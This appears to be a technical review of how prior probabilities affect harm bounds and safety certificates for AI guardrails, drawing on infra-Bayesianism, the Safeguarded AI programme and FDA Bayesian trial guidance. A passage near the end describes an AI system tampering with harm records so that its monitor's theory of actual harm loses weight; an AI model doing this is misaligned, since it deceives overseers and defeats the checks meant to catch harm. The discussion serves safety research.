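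### Imprecise priors for language models

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues have applied credal sets to AI systems in a method called HIP-LLM. They define reliability as the probability that a language model completes the next n tasks without a failure, when the mix of tasks matches what users actually send. A model that succeeds at 80 per cent of tasks has a reliability of about 11 per cent over ten tasks.

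The method works upward through a hierarchy whose lowest level, in the experiments, is four public sets of test questions. MBPP (basic Python exercises) and DS-1000 (data-science programming) form a coding domain, while BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) and RACE-H (school reading comprehension) form a reasoning domain. The success rates within a domain share a common average and a common measure of how tightly they cluster around it, so results on MBPP also inform the estimate for DS-1000. The domains are independent of each other. The method then combines the estimates into a figure for the whole model, weighting them by how often each kind of task occurs.

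The imprecision enters at the top level, through the four numbers that determine the prior for each domain's average and clustering. Each can lie anywhere in a range (1 to 12 for two of them, 1 to 25 for the other two). Unlike in the coin example, no formula gives the extreme answers, so the software samples 160 combinations per domain, calculates the posterior for each, and reports the lowest and highest results. A combination it didn't sample could give a more extreme result, so these limits are estimates of the true bounds.

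The clearest results come from a simulation in which the true success rate was 0.586. With 1,900 simulated tasks and correct weights, a conventional model with flat priors gave a median estimate of 0.578 and a 90 per cent interval from 0.549 to 0.606. HIP-LLM gave medians from 0.574 to 0.582, depending on the prior, and an outer interval from 0.545 to 0.610. Allowing for doubt about the prior therefore widened the interval by only about 14 per cent. The range of medians misses the true value, because it reflects disagreement among priors and leaves out the luck of the sample. Only the wider interval covers both. (The paper's figures for a larger simulation cannot all be right, since two of the ranges of medians fall below their own 90 per cent intervals.)

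The mix of tasks mattered far more than the prior. The tests covered four commercial models from 2024 and 2025. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.90 on BoolQ and 0.84 on RACE-H, so its reasoning score depends little on the mix. GPT-4o scored 0.91 on BoolQ and 0.55 on RACE-H. It succeeds about 87 per cent of the time if 10 per cent of the reasoning tasks resemble RACE-H and the rest resemble BoolQ, but only about 59 per cent of the time if 90 per cent resemble RACE-H.

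In practice, the mix of conditions is often uncertain too. *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues, 2025) uses imprecise priors to address this for self-driving cars. It divides driving conditions into 32 combinations of weather, road, time of day, traffic and speed. A credal set represents what can be learned from limited observations about how common each combination is on real roads. Comparing this credal set with the test scenarios gives a range for how badly the tests misrepresent real driving, and a wide range is a reason to collect more road data.

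It is easy to make mistakes when turning someone's beliefs into a credal set. The HIP-LLM paper gives the example of an assessor who expects a success rate between 0.8 and 0.9, and represents this with a Beta(a, b) prior in which a runs from 8 to 18 and b from 2 to 4. But those ranges also allow a = 8 and b = 4, which gives a mean of 0.67, so the set includes priors that the assessor would have rejected. This mistake makes the lower bound more cautious than intended, but poorly chosen ranges could just as easily leave out a pessimistic prior that the assessor takes seriously.

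These conditions also favour learning. The tests contain hundreds of failures, each failure is a wrong answer rather than a disaster, and every task starts in a new session with no memory of the last. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues say that agents whose tasks depend on each other need a different model.

### Choosing an action

A single probability distribution ranks actions by their expected value, but a set can rank the same two actions in opposite ways. Suppose an action brings a benefit of 1 unit and harm costs 1,000 units, so that the action is worth taking when its risk is below 0.001. After 300 harmless actions, with the prior on B between 0.4 and 0.7, the expected value of acting ranges from −0.14 to 0.58. Refusing is worth 0. Three well-known rules give three different answers:

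| Rule | How it compares the options | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case | Acting could be worth −0.14, refusing is always worth 0 | Refuse |
| Maximality (Walley) | Neither option is better under every distribution in the set | Either is permissible |
| Minimax regret | Acting could fall short of the better option by 0.14, refusing by 0.58 | Act |

Maximality best reflects the idea that the evidence may not settle a question, but a guardrail has to either allow or refuse an action. The worst-case rule suits a certificate because it compares the upper probability of harm with the threshold. But it ignores how well each distribution predicted the data. If the set contains B itself, with no weight on A, the rule refuses the action however many harmless actions came before it.

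One remedy is to give each distribution a weight that falls when it predicts badly. The founding thesis of the Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple wrote and Ammann has since replaced, refers to a rule of this type called minimax weighted expected regret. The rule multiplies each action's regret under each distribution by that distribution's weight, then selects the action whose largest weighted regret is smallest. Acting is worth 0.9 under A and −9 under B. If both start with the same weight, the rule selects refusal at first and switches to acting after 232 harmless actions, when B's weight has fallen to a tenth of A's. A conventional Bayesian with even prior odds would switch at the same point, so in this simple case the starting weights are equivalent to a prior.

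### Theories that describe only part of the world

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed infra-Bayesianism, which uses credal sets to deal with a different problem. Standard guarantees assume realizability, which means that one of the theories the AI system considers describes the whole world. No theory the system can compute is likely to do that, because the world contains the system itself and other things at least as complicated. An infra-Bayesian theory can be true without being complete, because it makes claims about some things and leaves the rest open.

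A theory of a chemical plant might predict that the chance of a leak on any day is at most 0.001 if a valve stays shut, and predict nothing about the weather, the customers or the staff. Formally, the theory assigns each policy a credal set of probability distributions over everything that could happen under that policy. The set contains every distribution that agrees with the claim about the valve, whatever probabilities it gives to everything else. An ordinary theory, which predicts everything, is the special case in which each credal set has one member.

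Within a theory, the agent judges each policy by its worst case, which is the highest expected loss under any distribution in the policy's credal set, and prefers the policy whose worst case is lowest. *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, an introductory series of articles, extends this to multi-step processes in which each step has a credal set of possible transitions. It treats them as games in which an opponent picks the least favourable transition each time. If the chance of failure at each step is between 0.0001 and 0.001, the upper probability of a failure within ten steps is 1 − 0.999¹⁰, or about 0.01. With this method, an engineer can group many detailed situations into one coarse state and still get a valid bound, as long as that state's range of probabilities covers them all.

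The framework also changes how updating works. The generalized Bayes rule rescales each distribution separately after the data come in, which is why a poor predictor keeps its full influence. In its general form, infra-Bayesianism rescales all of them by the same factor, so a distribution that made the data improbable has less mass and counts for less in the worst case. Each distribution is also paired with the losses the agent would have expected if the data had turned out differently. As a result, the agent's later choices agree with the plan it would have made at the start.

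### Regret bounds and the prior over partial theories

Regret measures how much an agent loses by having to learn. For an infra-Bayesian theory, it is the worst-case expected loss of the agent's policy minus the lowest worst-case expected loss the agent could achieve if it knew the theory from the start. A class of theories is learnable if some agent's regret tends to zero for every theory in the class as the agent gives more and more weight to the distant future.

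Suppose the true partial theory says that one machine succeeds at least 60 per cent of the time and that another succeeds between 30 and 90 per cent of the time. An agent with vanishing regret will in the long run succeed at least about 60 per cent of the time, even if no theory it considers can predict exactly what the second machine will do. If the second machine actually succeeds 80 per cent of the time, the agent may never discover this. A theory that makes no claims provides no such guarantee, even though it is always true.

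*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) proves upper and lower bounds on regret for a wide class of problems. Nature can choose any distribution that the true theory allows, and can adapt its choices to the agent's earlier actions. The upper and lower bounds do not match, but they are close enough to determine in which problems regret falls as a power of the number of rounds. The paper does not address how much computation the agent would need.

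These theorems weaken the realizability assumption considerably, because a true theory no longer has to be complete. They are less useful for certifying a particular action. A regret bound limits only the total loss from learning, so an agent can cause serious harm on the third step and still have low regret over a million steps. Problems with traps, in which a single mistake does permanent damage, are generally not learnable, because the agent cannot find out which action is the trap without risking that damage.

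The agent also needs a way to combine its theories, usually a prior. An infra-Bayesian agent can assign each partial theory a probability and choose the policy with the lowest worst-case loss, averaged over the theories with these probabilities. The credal set covers what a theory leaves open, and the prior determines how much the agent should sacrifice under one theory to do better under another.

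That prior affects the guarantee. Regret is never negative, so if the average regret across all theories is r, the regret under a theory with prior p is at most r / p. If r is 0.001 and losses are between 0 and 1, a theory with a prior of 0.01 has a regret of at most 0.1, but for a theory with a prior of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ the bound is useless. An agent can avoid a prior by minimising its regret under the worst theory in the class, but a useful bound that covers every theory equally is usually possible only if the class excludes very complicated ones. Choosing how complicated a theory to allow is the same kind of commitment as choosing s for the coin. Another option is to start from a simplicity prior over complete theories and replace each one with a partial theory that is easier to compute, but this brings back the dependence on a programming language.

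Credal sets can also arise inside the universal prior. Some programs stop producing output, so the probabilities of all possible next observations can add up to less than 1. The usual interpretation for AIXI, Hutter's idealised agent, is that the missing probability is the chance that the agent dies and receives no further reward. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, argue that interpreting it as total ignorance about what comes next is just as natural. They calculate expected values with the Choquet integral, a method from imprecise probability that assigns the missing probability to the worst continuation.

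For example, suppose an action leads to a total reward of 1 with probability 0.9, and the other 0.1 of probability is missing. If the missing 0.1 is the chance of death, and death is worth zero, the action is worth 0.9. If it stands for ignorance, and the worst possible future is worth −10, the action is worth 0.9 − (0.1 × 10), or −0.1. The two readings agree when the worst possible future is worth zero, and Wyeth and Hutter recover AIXI's standard values as a special case. Their approach makes the agent cautious about what its programs fail to predict, but the weights on the programs still come from the universal prior.

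### What remains of the idea in Safeguarded AI

Safeguarded AI, the programme that Ammann now directs, tried to put sets of probabilities into practice on a large scale. In its founding thesis, Dalrymple called for a framework that held Bayesian and Knightian uncertainty "within one monad", a mathematical structure for chaining uncertain steps together. In April 2024, the programme invited researchers to develop the theory, with up to £3.5 million for the first year. The call argued that probability alone overstates what people know. It said that world models should therefore define classes of probabilistic models, and that a system should count as safe only if the probability of harm stayed below an agreed limit for every model in the class. It recommended credal sets as "an elegant baseline" for combining the two kinds of uncertainty.

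An electricity grid shows how the combination would work. Engineers may have good statistics on transformer failures but no defensible probability for how much power a large customer will decide to use. The certificate averages over the failures and takes the worst case over the customer's decisions. If the probability of a blackout is 0.0001 when the customer uses little power and 0.0008 when it uses a lot, the certificate reports 0.0008. Somebody still has to decide which unknowns get probabilities and which get worst cases, a choice the founding thesis left to the people who build and audit the models.

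In the current thesis, Ammann still wants a framework that "hosts both Bayesian and Knightian uncertainty", and lists moving from probabilistic to imprecise probabilistic models as one way to widen the range of systems that people can verify. A specification can still be an upper bound on the probability of harm, compared with what would have happened if the AI had done nothing.

However, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds the programme, has dropped much of the planned work on calculating such bounds. The original machine-learning branch, which it cut, was going to train AI systems to estimate probabilities and to search for the worst-case values of unknowns that have no probability. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) attributes the change to rapid progress in frontier AI, which made general modelling and proof tools a better investment than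 specialised AI systems to use them.

Of the 22 theory projects in Ammann's programme, 15 are active and seven have closed, including Kosoy's "Learning-Theoretic AI Safety", the project most directly concerned with learning from partial theories. Its closure does not necessarily reflect a judgement on infra-Bayesianism, since the first round of funding was always due to end in September 2025.

The first applications are eight cybersecurity projects, on which Ammann's programme is spending £22 million. They will test whether AI can help to prove that real software and hardware are secure. A proof that a program meets its specification usually needs no prior, so even if they all succeeded, they would provide little evidence about how to choose a credal set for an AI system acting in the wider world.

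## The view that one declared prior should be justified and stress-tested

Robust analysis and credal sets give an assessor a range of answers. Regulators who already handle Bayesian evidence usually want one answer, from a prior that the developer declares and justifies before the data arrive. Sensitivity analysis, which repeats the calculation with other priors, shows how much that answer depends on the choice of prior. Salako and Muhammad observe that some ignorance about the prior may be acceptable if the answers hardly differ. If they differ a lot, a reviewer has to judge whether the declared prior is justified well enough to rely on.

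### What the FDA asks for

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines and medical devices, has published guidance on Bayesian trials of both. The device guidance has been final since 2010, and the guidance for drugs and biological products is a draft from January 2026. Neither document is legally binding, and companies can propose other methods.

The FDA's *Guidance for the Use of Bayesian Statistics in Medical Device Clinical Trials* (2010) acknowledges that different priors can produce different decisions. The company should therefore agree on the prior and the statistical model with the agency before the trial begins. A later change to either may undermine the results. An FDA advisory panel may still question the prior after the agency has agreed to it.

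Under the FDA's *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), a company writes the full prior into the trial protocol, with the prior's assumptions and the evidence for each. If the prior draws on outside studies, the company describes every source it used or left out and gives its reasons. After the trial, it reports the results under alternative priors and supplies the code. The FDA had already relied on a Bayesian analysis when it approved Rebyota in 2022, which prevents repeat infections with the gut bacterium *C. difficile*. The analysis of Rebyota's main trial formally incorporated data from an earlier trial.

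A Bayesian trial typically succeeds if the posterior probability of a worthwhile benefit exceeds some cut-off. The FDA describes two main ways to set the cut-off. One is to interpret the posterior directly, so that a 0.98 probability of benefit leaves a 0.02 probability that the drug doesn't work. The accuracy of the conclusion then depends strongly on the prior. The other is to calibrate the cut-off to limit how often an ineffective drug would pass, typically to 2.5 per cent of the time.

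Calibration would change the certificate in the running example, where actions cause harm at a rate of 0.0001 under theory A and 0.01 under theory B, and the guardrail's threshold is 0.001. A developer who declares even odds can meet the threshold with 232 harmless actions. But if B is true, a test of 232 actions has about a 10 per cent chance of ending without harm. Reducing that chance to 2.5 per cent takes 368 harmless actions, the same number a developer would need after declaring a prior of about 0.80 on B. The advantage of calibration is that the error rate under B no longer depends on anyone's prior, but it does depend on having chosen the right harm rate for B. A system with a harm rate of 0.005, five times the threshold, would pass the 368-action test about 16 per cent of the time.

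### Where a declared prior can come from

Expert judgement is one source for the prior. In a structured elicitation, an organiser chooses the experts, records their interests and gives them all the same summary of the evidence. Each expert first answers privately, so that nobody simply follows the most senior person. For an unknown rate, the organiser usually asks for a few quantiles, such as the median, and fits a curve to them. The experts then compare answers, explain their differences and revise. The organiser combines the final answers by a rule fixed in advance and tells the experts what the combined prior implies, in case it implies something that none of them believes.

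Suppose three experts give theory B probabilities of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.8. Their average is 0.57, and the action passes after 300 harmless ones. If the organiser had invited someone who said 0.7 instead of the first expert, the average would have been 0.70 and the action would have failed. Whoever picks the panel can therefore influence the result, even when the procedure is careful. In the 2026 draft, the FDA accepts that elicitation can help decide how much a trial should rely on outside data, but wants companies to consult it first and fix the method in advance. In its experience with devices, the FDA has found priors controversial when they are based mainly on opinion, and usually less so when they are based on data.

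A reference prior comes from a formal rule. The obvious rule, equal weight on every value, depends on how one describes the unknown. If the harm rate per action can be anything from 0 to 1, equal weight on every rate puts 90 per cent of the prior above 0.1. Equal weight on every factor of ten between one in a million and 1 puts only a sixth of it there. In 1946 Harold Jeffreys proposed a rule that gives the same prior whichever description one starts from. It weights each value by the square root of the Fisher information, which measures how sharply data can distinguish that value from its neighbours. For a harm rate x, the prior density is then proportional to

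1 / √[x(1 − x)]

This prior acts like half a harmful action and half a harmless one. After k harmful actions out of n, the expected harm rate is

(k + 1/2) / (n + 1)

After 300 harmless actions the result is 0.0017, so the guardrail blocks the next action. The figure falls to 0.001 after 499 harmless actions, or after 998 under a uniform prior. Statisticians describe both priors as noninformative, but the uniform prior requires a record twice as long. The FDA recognises that no single approach to such priors is universally preferred. It also warns that, when the data provide little information about a quantity, a noninformative prior can put weight on values known to be unlikely and so strongly affect the estimate.

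Jeffreys' rule applies to continuous quantities, so it does not apply to a choice between theories A and B. Equal weights are the natural substitute, but they depend on how the theories are listed. If theory B is split into two variants with the same harm rate, equal weights on the three theories give those variants a combined prior of two thirds. That is just enough to block an action that even odds between A and B would have allowed.

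A sceptical prior is deliberately weighted against the conclusion the developer wants. The FDA suggests one for cases such as a new drug when closely related drugs have repeatedly failed, though it notes that sceptical priors have not been standard in drug development. Sceptical priors also guard against stopping a trial early because of lucky initial results. In the running example, a sceptic with a prior of 0.9 on B needs 453 harmless actions before allowing the next one, and a sceptic with a prior of 0.99 needs 694. The additional testing may be worthwhile for a certificate that has to convince outsiders, since nobody can accuse the developer of tilting the prior in its own favour.

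The prior can also come from earlier data. The FDA's standard case is a drug already tested in adults and now being tested in children. If the adult results counted in full, they would meet the usual criteria for success on their own and would often outweigh the children's results. One solution, a power prior, gives each adult patient a fixed fraction of the weight given to each child in the new trial.

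An AI developer might want to reuse the record of an older version in the same way. Suppose the old version took 5,000 actions without causing harm and the new one has taken 300. Starting from the Jeffreys prior, the new version passes if each old action counts for at least 4 per cent of a new one. The developer and the auditor can then debate whether the old actions deserve that much weight. The FDA's criteria for relevance would help them decide, since they include how recent the data are and whether conditions have changed.

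Other methods decide how much to borrow by comparing the old data with the new. A mixture prior, for example, might give equal weight to the Jeffreys prior and to the prior that counts the old record in full. The FDA notes that such methods borrow less when the two datasets disagree, which protects against a misleading source. The protection is weak when harm is rare. After 300 harmless actions, the weight on the old record rises from 50 to about 97 per cent, because the two records look alike. Yet a new version with a harm rate of 0.003 would complete 300 actions without harm about 41 per cent of the time.

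### Priors for nuclear equipment

American nuclear engineers have used priors for decades in probabilistic risk assessment, which uses the failure rates of a plant's parts to estimate how often the plant might have a serious accident. A single plant may never have had a particular valve fail, so analysts commonly take a prior from industry-wide records and update it with the plant's own data. When they have no useful industry data, they can use the Jeffreys prior.

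A compromise between the two is the constrained noninformative prior. The analyst supplies a mean failure rate, m, and a formal rule makes the rest of the distribution as diffuse as that mean allows. For failures over time, the resulting prior is equivalent to having already seen half a failure in 0.5 / m hours. After k failures in t hours, the expected rate is

(k + 0.5) / (t + 0.5 / m)

The formula also applies to the running example if we count actions instead of hours. A prior mean of 0.0001 carries as much weight as 5,000 actions, and the expected rate after 300 harmless actions is about 0.00009. A prior mean of 0.01 carries only as much weight as 50 actions and gives an expected rate of 0.0014, which is above the threshold. The verdict changes at a prior mean of 0.0025.

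The problem with the first of these priors is clear from its effective sample size, the FDA's measure of a prior's influence. This is the number of patients, or here actions, that would carry the same amount of information as the prior. The prior with a mean of 0.0001 is equivalent to 5,000 of the 5,300 actions behind the final estimate, or 94 per cent. "Noninformative" describes how widely the prior spreads around its mean, but the choice of mean can still determine the estimate.

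An advantage of industry-wide priors is that a plant's owner cannot adjust them to suit one plant. But a standard prior may still be hard to check. For common cause failures, in which one fault disables several backups together, analysts kept using priors from the early 2000s for many years, though nobody had published how they were developed. Analysts later updated some of these priors with data from 1997 to 2015.

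It's doubtful that much of this could carry over to advanced AI. There are many pumps similar to a new one, with long service records, but a new general-purpose AI system may differ from its predecessors in exactly the abilities that make it dangerous. An average over earlier systems would then be a weak guide.

### Stress-testing the prior

A prior predictive check examines what the prior implies about observable data. The analyst draws a theory from the prior, simulates data from it, and repeats this many times. If the simulated data look absurd to people who know the subject, something is wrong with the prior. With only two theories, the analyst can calculate the implications by simple arithmetic instead. Even odds imply an average of about 1.5 harmful actions in 300 and a 51 per cent chance of none. A prior of 0.9 on B implies an average of 2.7 harmful actions and a 14 per cent chance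 of none.

The two noninformative priors, the uniform and the Jeffreys, do badly on this check. Both imply an average of 150 harmful actions in 300. The chance of a clean record is 1 in 301 under the uniform prior and about 3 per cent under the Jeffreys prior. Nobody who expected 150 harmful actions would have let the system start, so these priors don't describe anyone's beliefs, though they may still serve as a deliberately cautious convention.

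After the test, the same calculation can reveal prior-data conflict, meaning the data would have been surprising under the prior. The FDA wants companies to simulate such conflicts when designing a trial and to check for them when reporting the results.

Power-scaling tests how strongly the answer responds to the prior. The analyst raises every prior probability to some power and rescales the results to add up to 1. Powers above 1 sharpen the prior, and powers between 0 and 1 flatten it. With two theories, this raises the prior odds to the same power. A developer who declares a prior of 0.6 on B has prior odds of 1.5 and reports an averaged risk of 0.0008. Squaring the odds raises them to 2.25 and the risk to 0.0011, so the action fails. The verdict changes at a power of about 1.7.

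The analyst can also scale the likelihood, which is like having more or less data, and compare the effect with that of scaling the prior. In complicated models, software can often do this by reweighting samples from the original posterior, which takes much less computation than repeating the whole calculation. But raising even odds to any power leaves them even, so power-scaling shows no sensitivity to a prior of 0.5, even though changing it to 0.7 would reverse the verdict.

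The FDA also distinguishes the analysis prior, which the company uses in the final calculation, from design priors, which it uses to simulate how the trial would perform. The two need not match, and some design priors should be pessimistic. In the running example, with an analysis prior of even odds, a system earns a certificate after 300 harmless actions. If half of the systems submitted are like B, about 5 per cent of the certificates will go to such systems, rising to 31 per cent if nine in ten are like B.

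### Finding the tipping point

All these tests start from a declared prior and move away from it. Tipping-point analysis starts from the verdict and asks what prior would reverse it. For theories A and B the calculation has three steps. First, find the posterior on B, q, at which the averaged risk equals the threshold:

0.0001 × (1 − q) + 0.01 × q = 0.001

This gives q = 0.091, or odds of 1 to 10. The 300 harmless actions divided the odds on B by about 19.8, so multiplying by 19.8 recovers the prior odds of 1.98 to 1, or a probability of 0.66.

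| Harmless actions so far | Prior on B above which the next action fails |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.09 |
| 100 | 0.21 |
| 300 | 0.66 |
| 500 | 0.94 |
| 1,000 | 0.9995 |

An auditor can argue about these numbers directly. After 300 harmless actions, the auditor need only decide whether a reasonable person could have given theory B more than about two chances in three beforehand. Someone who knows that most comparable systems turned out to be like B would refuse to sign. After 1,000 harmless actions, an objector would need to have been almost certain of B beforehand and would have to justify that certainty.

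The tipping point depends on the harm rates the theories predict as well as on the length of the record. If theory B has a harm rate of 0.004 instead of 0.01, the tipping point after 300 actions falls from 0.66 to 0.49, and a developer who declared even odds would no longer pass. The certificate is harder to obtain in this case because 300 harmless actions are much weaker evidence against the milder theory. An auditor should therefore ask for the tipping point across a range of harm rates.

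A single tipping point exists only when there are two theories. With three, the priors at which the verdict changes form a line. With thousands, they form a surface that nobody can inspect, so the analyst has to choose which directions of change in the prior to report.

### When the developer chooses the prior

A developer usually wants its system to pass and can often work out in advance which priors will let it. In Undark's *Why the FDA Is Embracing Old Math for New Drugs* (2026), the epidemiologist and statistician Sander Greenland fears that the FDA is giving drug researchers the same opportunity to choose favorable priors. Greenland once taught a workshop on Bayesian methods at the agency but has since soured on them. His main complaint concerns "weakly informative" priors, which are supposed to have little influence on the results. The term has no standard definition, and Greenland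 has reviewed studies whose supposedly weak priors pushed the results heavily towards one outcome.

Sensitivity analysis does not solve this if the developer also picks the alternative priors. After 300 harmless actions, a developer could declare a prior of 0.5 on B, repeat the calculation with 0.4 and 0.6, and truthfully report that the action passed every time. An opponent could choose 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 and report that it failed every time. The tipping point is harder to manipulate because it doesn't depend on which alternatives are tested, although the developer can still shift it by choosing the theories.

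Registering the prior before the test stops a developer from adjusting it to fit the results, but not from choosing a lenient prior in the first place. Anyone planning a test of 300 actions can calculate 0.66 beforehand and register 0.6. The meaning of "before" is also unclear for an AI system whose developers have watched it throughout training. Drug companies face a similar problem when they build a prior from trials whose results they already know. The FDA suggests that deciding how much to borrow from those trials before seeing their results can help. It also wants a prespecified list of criteria for selecting studies, and an explanation of how the company avoided favouring the most flattering ones.

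A stronger remedy is to have someone else set the prior, or at least approve it. The FDA requires companies to get its agreement on the prior in advance, which in effect gives it a veto. For devices, it also repeats the company's calculations, sometimes with different software. This works only if the agency holds firm. Greenland told Undark that the FDA has a record of making exceptions to its own guidelines, though others are more confident that it can keep priors under control.

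Publication would let outsiders test their own alternative priors, but they would need the theories, the likelihoods and the record, some of which a developer may regard as secret. The drug industry has already raised this kind of objection. *Industry asks FDA to affirm Bayesian methods guidance applies broadly to drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that the Duke-Margolis Institute for Health Policy told the FDA that companies may not always be able to share raw data, complete datasets or algorithms. PhRMA, the main American drug lobby, warned that heavy demands for justification could discourage the use of even noninformative priors, which contain fewer assumptions to justify. The Biotechnology Innovation Organization asked the FDA not to require more paperwork for Bayesian trials than for conventional ones.

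These complaints have some merit, because a company that finds the Bayesian route too burdensome can go back to a conventional trial. Conventional trials have well-understood error rates, so patients lose little protection. But an AI developer who abandons a Bayesian certificate may have no comparable alternative. The burden would then have to be weighed against the risk of having no stated harm bound.

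### How close AI practice is to this

AI developers have begun to write safety cases, which are structured arguments, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. Barrett and colleagues know of no standard guidelines for how developers of the most advanced systems should assess confidence in their safety cases. Engineering standards for cars and aircraft software define how much rigour a given level of risk requires. Without an equivalent, AI developers must decide for themselves how much assurance is enough, which is the conflict of interest that the FDA's process tries to control.

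Barrett and colleagues approximate structured elicitation with a panel of language models. The models follow the Delphi method, giving estimates over several rounds and revising them after seeing one another's reasoning. Outsiders can read the reasoning behind each number, but whoever selects the models and writes the prompts has much the same influence as someone who selects a human panel.

They also separate the probability in a claim from confidence in the argument for it. A developer might have little confidence in an argument that a system poses no risk, but much more in an argument that the risk is below some limit. In a Bayesian certificate, an averaged risk of 0.0006 is the claim, and doubts about the prior reduce confidence in the argument for it. A developer who reports only the averaged risk omits the information that the tipping point would give about that confidence.

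Barrett and colleagues' most practical recommendation is to use challengers from outside the company whose explicit task is to find flaws in its reasoning, because developers inevitably have blind spots about their own systems. A challenger reviewing a declared prior could dispute the number, the list of alternatives or the theories themselves.

The choice of theories may matter most, because changing the prior weights cannot add a theory the analyst left out. Whatever prior the analyst puts on A and B, the averaged risk stays between 0.0001 and 0.01. If a third theory is true and the next action has an even chance of causing harm, no sensitivity analysis limited to A and B will reveal that risk. Once a challenger names the third theory, the analyst can calculate how much prior weight it would need to overturn the verdict.

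## Whether any theory under consideration is true

A challenger can add a missing theory only if somebody thinks of it. Until then its prior is zero. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood, so the theory's posterior is also zero, even if the data favour it over every listed theory by a factor of a million. The posteriors of the listed theories add up to 1, so one of them can come close to certainty without being true.

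### What the posterior does when the truth is missing

Suppose an AI system runs a chemical plant and plans to open a valve for the first time. It considers two theories, each of which predicts how often a pressure sensor will give a warning on an ordinary day and how likely a leak is if the valve opens. A pipe behind the valve has cracked, but neither theory includes the pipe.

| Theory | Prior | Chance of a warning on an ordinary day | Chance of a leak if the valve opens |
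|---|---|---|---|
| Sound valve | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.0001 |
| Worn valve | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.01 |
| Cracked pipe (true) | 0 | 0.15 | 0.05 |

Over 300 days the sensor gives 45 warnings, which is the average under the true theory. The odds on a sound valve against a worn one are then

(0.10 / 0.30)⁴⁵ × (0.90 / 0.70)²⁵⁵ ≈ 2.3 million to 1

The averaged risk of a leak is 0.0001. The cautious set gives the same figure unless α is below about 4 × 10⁻⁷, and even then the harm bound rises only to 0.01. The true risk is 0.05, so a guardrail with a threshold of 0.001 allows an action whose risk is 50 times the threshold. After 3,000 days at the same rate of warnings, the odds in favor of the wrong theory would be more than 10⁶³ to 1.

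In general, the posterior concentrates on whichever listed theories have the smallest KL divergence from the truth. Here the divergence is 0.012 nats per day for the sound-valve theory and 0.061 for the worn-valve theory. Bengio and colleagues note that their convergence result for independent data still holds in this form when the true theory is missing. The harm bound does not, because the divergence measures only how well a theory predicts the sensor, and a theory can predict the sensor fairly well while being badly wrong about the leak.

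*Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (Jewson 2026) reviews what statisticians know about cases where no model under consideration is true. In models with finitely many parameters, the prior's influence fades as data accumulate, but more data generally do not repair a wrong model. The stated uncertainty also becomes unreliable, since a 95 per cent interval may not cover even the best-fitting parameter value 95 per cent of the time. One remedy is to give the data less weight by raising the likelihood to a power below 1. With a power of 0.1, the odds on a sound valve fall to about 4 to 1 and the averaged risk rises to 0.002, which is enough to block the action. But no power can raise the averaged risk above 0.01, the highest risk under either theory.

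A very small prior on the cracked pipe would have had a larger effect. With a prior of 0.001, its posterior after 300 days is about 0.07. The averaged risk is then 0.0037, while a cautious set with α at 0.01 gives the correct figure of 0.05.

An analyst who hadn't thought of the pipe could still notice that something is wrong. The sound-valve theory predicts about 30 warnings in 300 days, and the worn-valve theory predicts 90. The observed 45 is nearly three standard deviations above the first prediction and half the second. Evans, in *Review (MR3407720) for Mathematical Reviews*, recommends checking the model before the prior, and treating the model as suspect if the data are surprising under every theory in it. However, if a cracked pipe also produced warnings on 10 per cent of days, the sensor data would fit the sound-valve theory, and the analyst couldn't detect the crack from them.

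Estimates of rare events are especially prone to this kind of error. Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan consider someone who fits a bell curve to data from some other distribution. With enough data, the fitted curve has the right mean and standard deviation. Under the bell curve, the chance of a value at least six standard deviations from the mean is about two in a billion. Under another distribution with the same mean and standard deviation, it can be as high as 1 in 36, about 14 million times higher. They admit that anyone with a moderate amount of data would spot such an extreme case. It is much harder to spot a distribution that looks like a bell curve in the middle but has fatter tails, which is where catastrophes lie.

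Data can also count against a true theory of harm. Bengio and colleagues compare a theory of when harm occurs with a theory of when harm is recorded. The two make the same predictions as long as the records are accurate. If the AI system tampers with the records, the new entries match the second theory, and the first tends to lose weight even though the certificate depends on it. With a small enough α, both theories are very likely to stay in the cautious set until the records first become inaccurate, so the guardrail can block the first attempt at tampering if the theory of actual harm counts tampering as harmful.

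### The circularity objection

*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, an unsigned note, uses the problem of missing theories to raise a general objection to the harm bound of Bengio and colleagues. The bound holds only if the true theory has a prior above zero. Confirming this would require showing that the set of theories under consideration includes one that describes the world correctly at the level of detail relevant to harm. The note argues that, for a system acting in open-ended settings, this amounts to verifying the world model. The bound would then assume a solution to the safety problem it was supposed to address.

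The author submitted the note to LessWrong, an online forum, which automatically rejected it under a rule against text written with the help of language models. The argument is still worth answering, because it doesn't depend on who or what wrote it. The author presents it as a description of the work that remains, and expects the mathematical part to be tractable.

A wrong model can still give an approximate guarantee, so the note's claim that a wrong model voids the guarantee completely is too strong. Suppose a listed theory T is slightly wrong, but over the period in question T and the truth never differ by more than η in the probability they give to any event, including harm. If T were true, it would stay in the cautious set with probability at least 1 − δ, so in reality it stays there with probability at least 1 − δ − η. The probability that the guardrail allows a proposed action and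 the action does harm is also at most η higher than it would be if T were true.

So the guarantee weakens gradually if some listed theory is nearly true. In the valve example, however, η is at least 0.8 for the sound-valve theory, because small daily errors add up over 300 days. If the observations include something as detailed as video, no theory anyone could write down is likely to be nearly true.

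### Asking less of the true theory

A better reply is to replace realizability with an assumption that someone can defend without first verifying the whole world model. A universal prior covers every computable theory, so it assumes only that the world is computable. One can argue for that without knowing anything about valves, which avoids the circularity. The assumption need not hold exactly. Even if no program can calculate the true rate of warnings, the set contains programs that match it to as many digits as the data can distinguish. But a universal prior may give the true theory a tiny prior probability, and it includes theories with a single disastrous exception, which inflate the harm bound. No real system can compute the universal prior, and any practical substitute covers only some of the theories, so one must again ask what it leaves out.

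Bengio and colleagues list partial theories as one of the open problems. They would like bounds that need only partial explanations, like those cautious people come up with when they consider what could go wrong before making a risky decision. The prior would then not have to give weight to a single correct model of everything.

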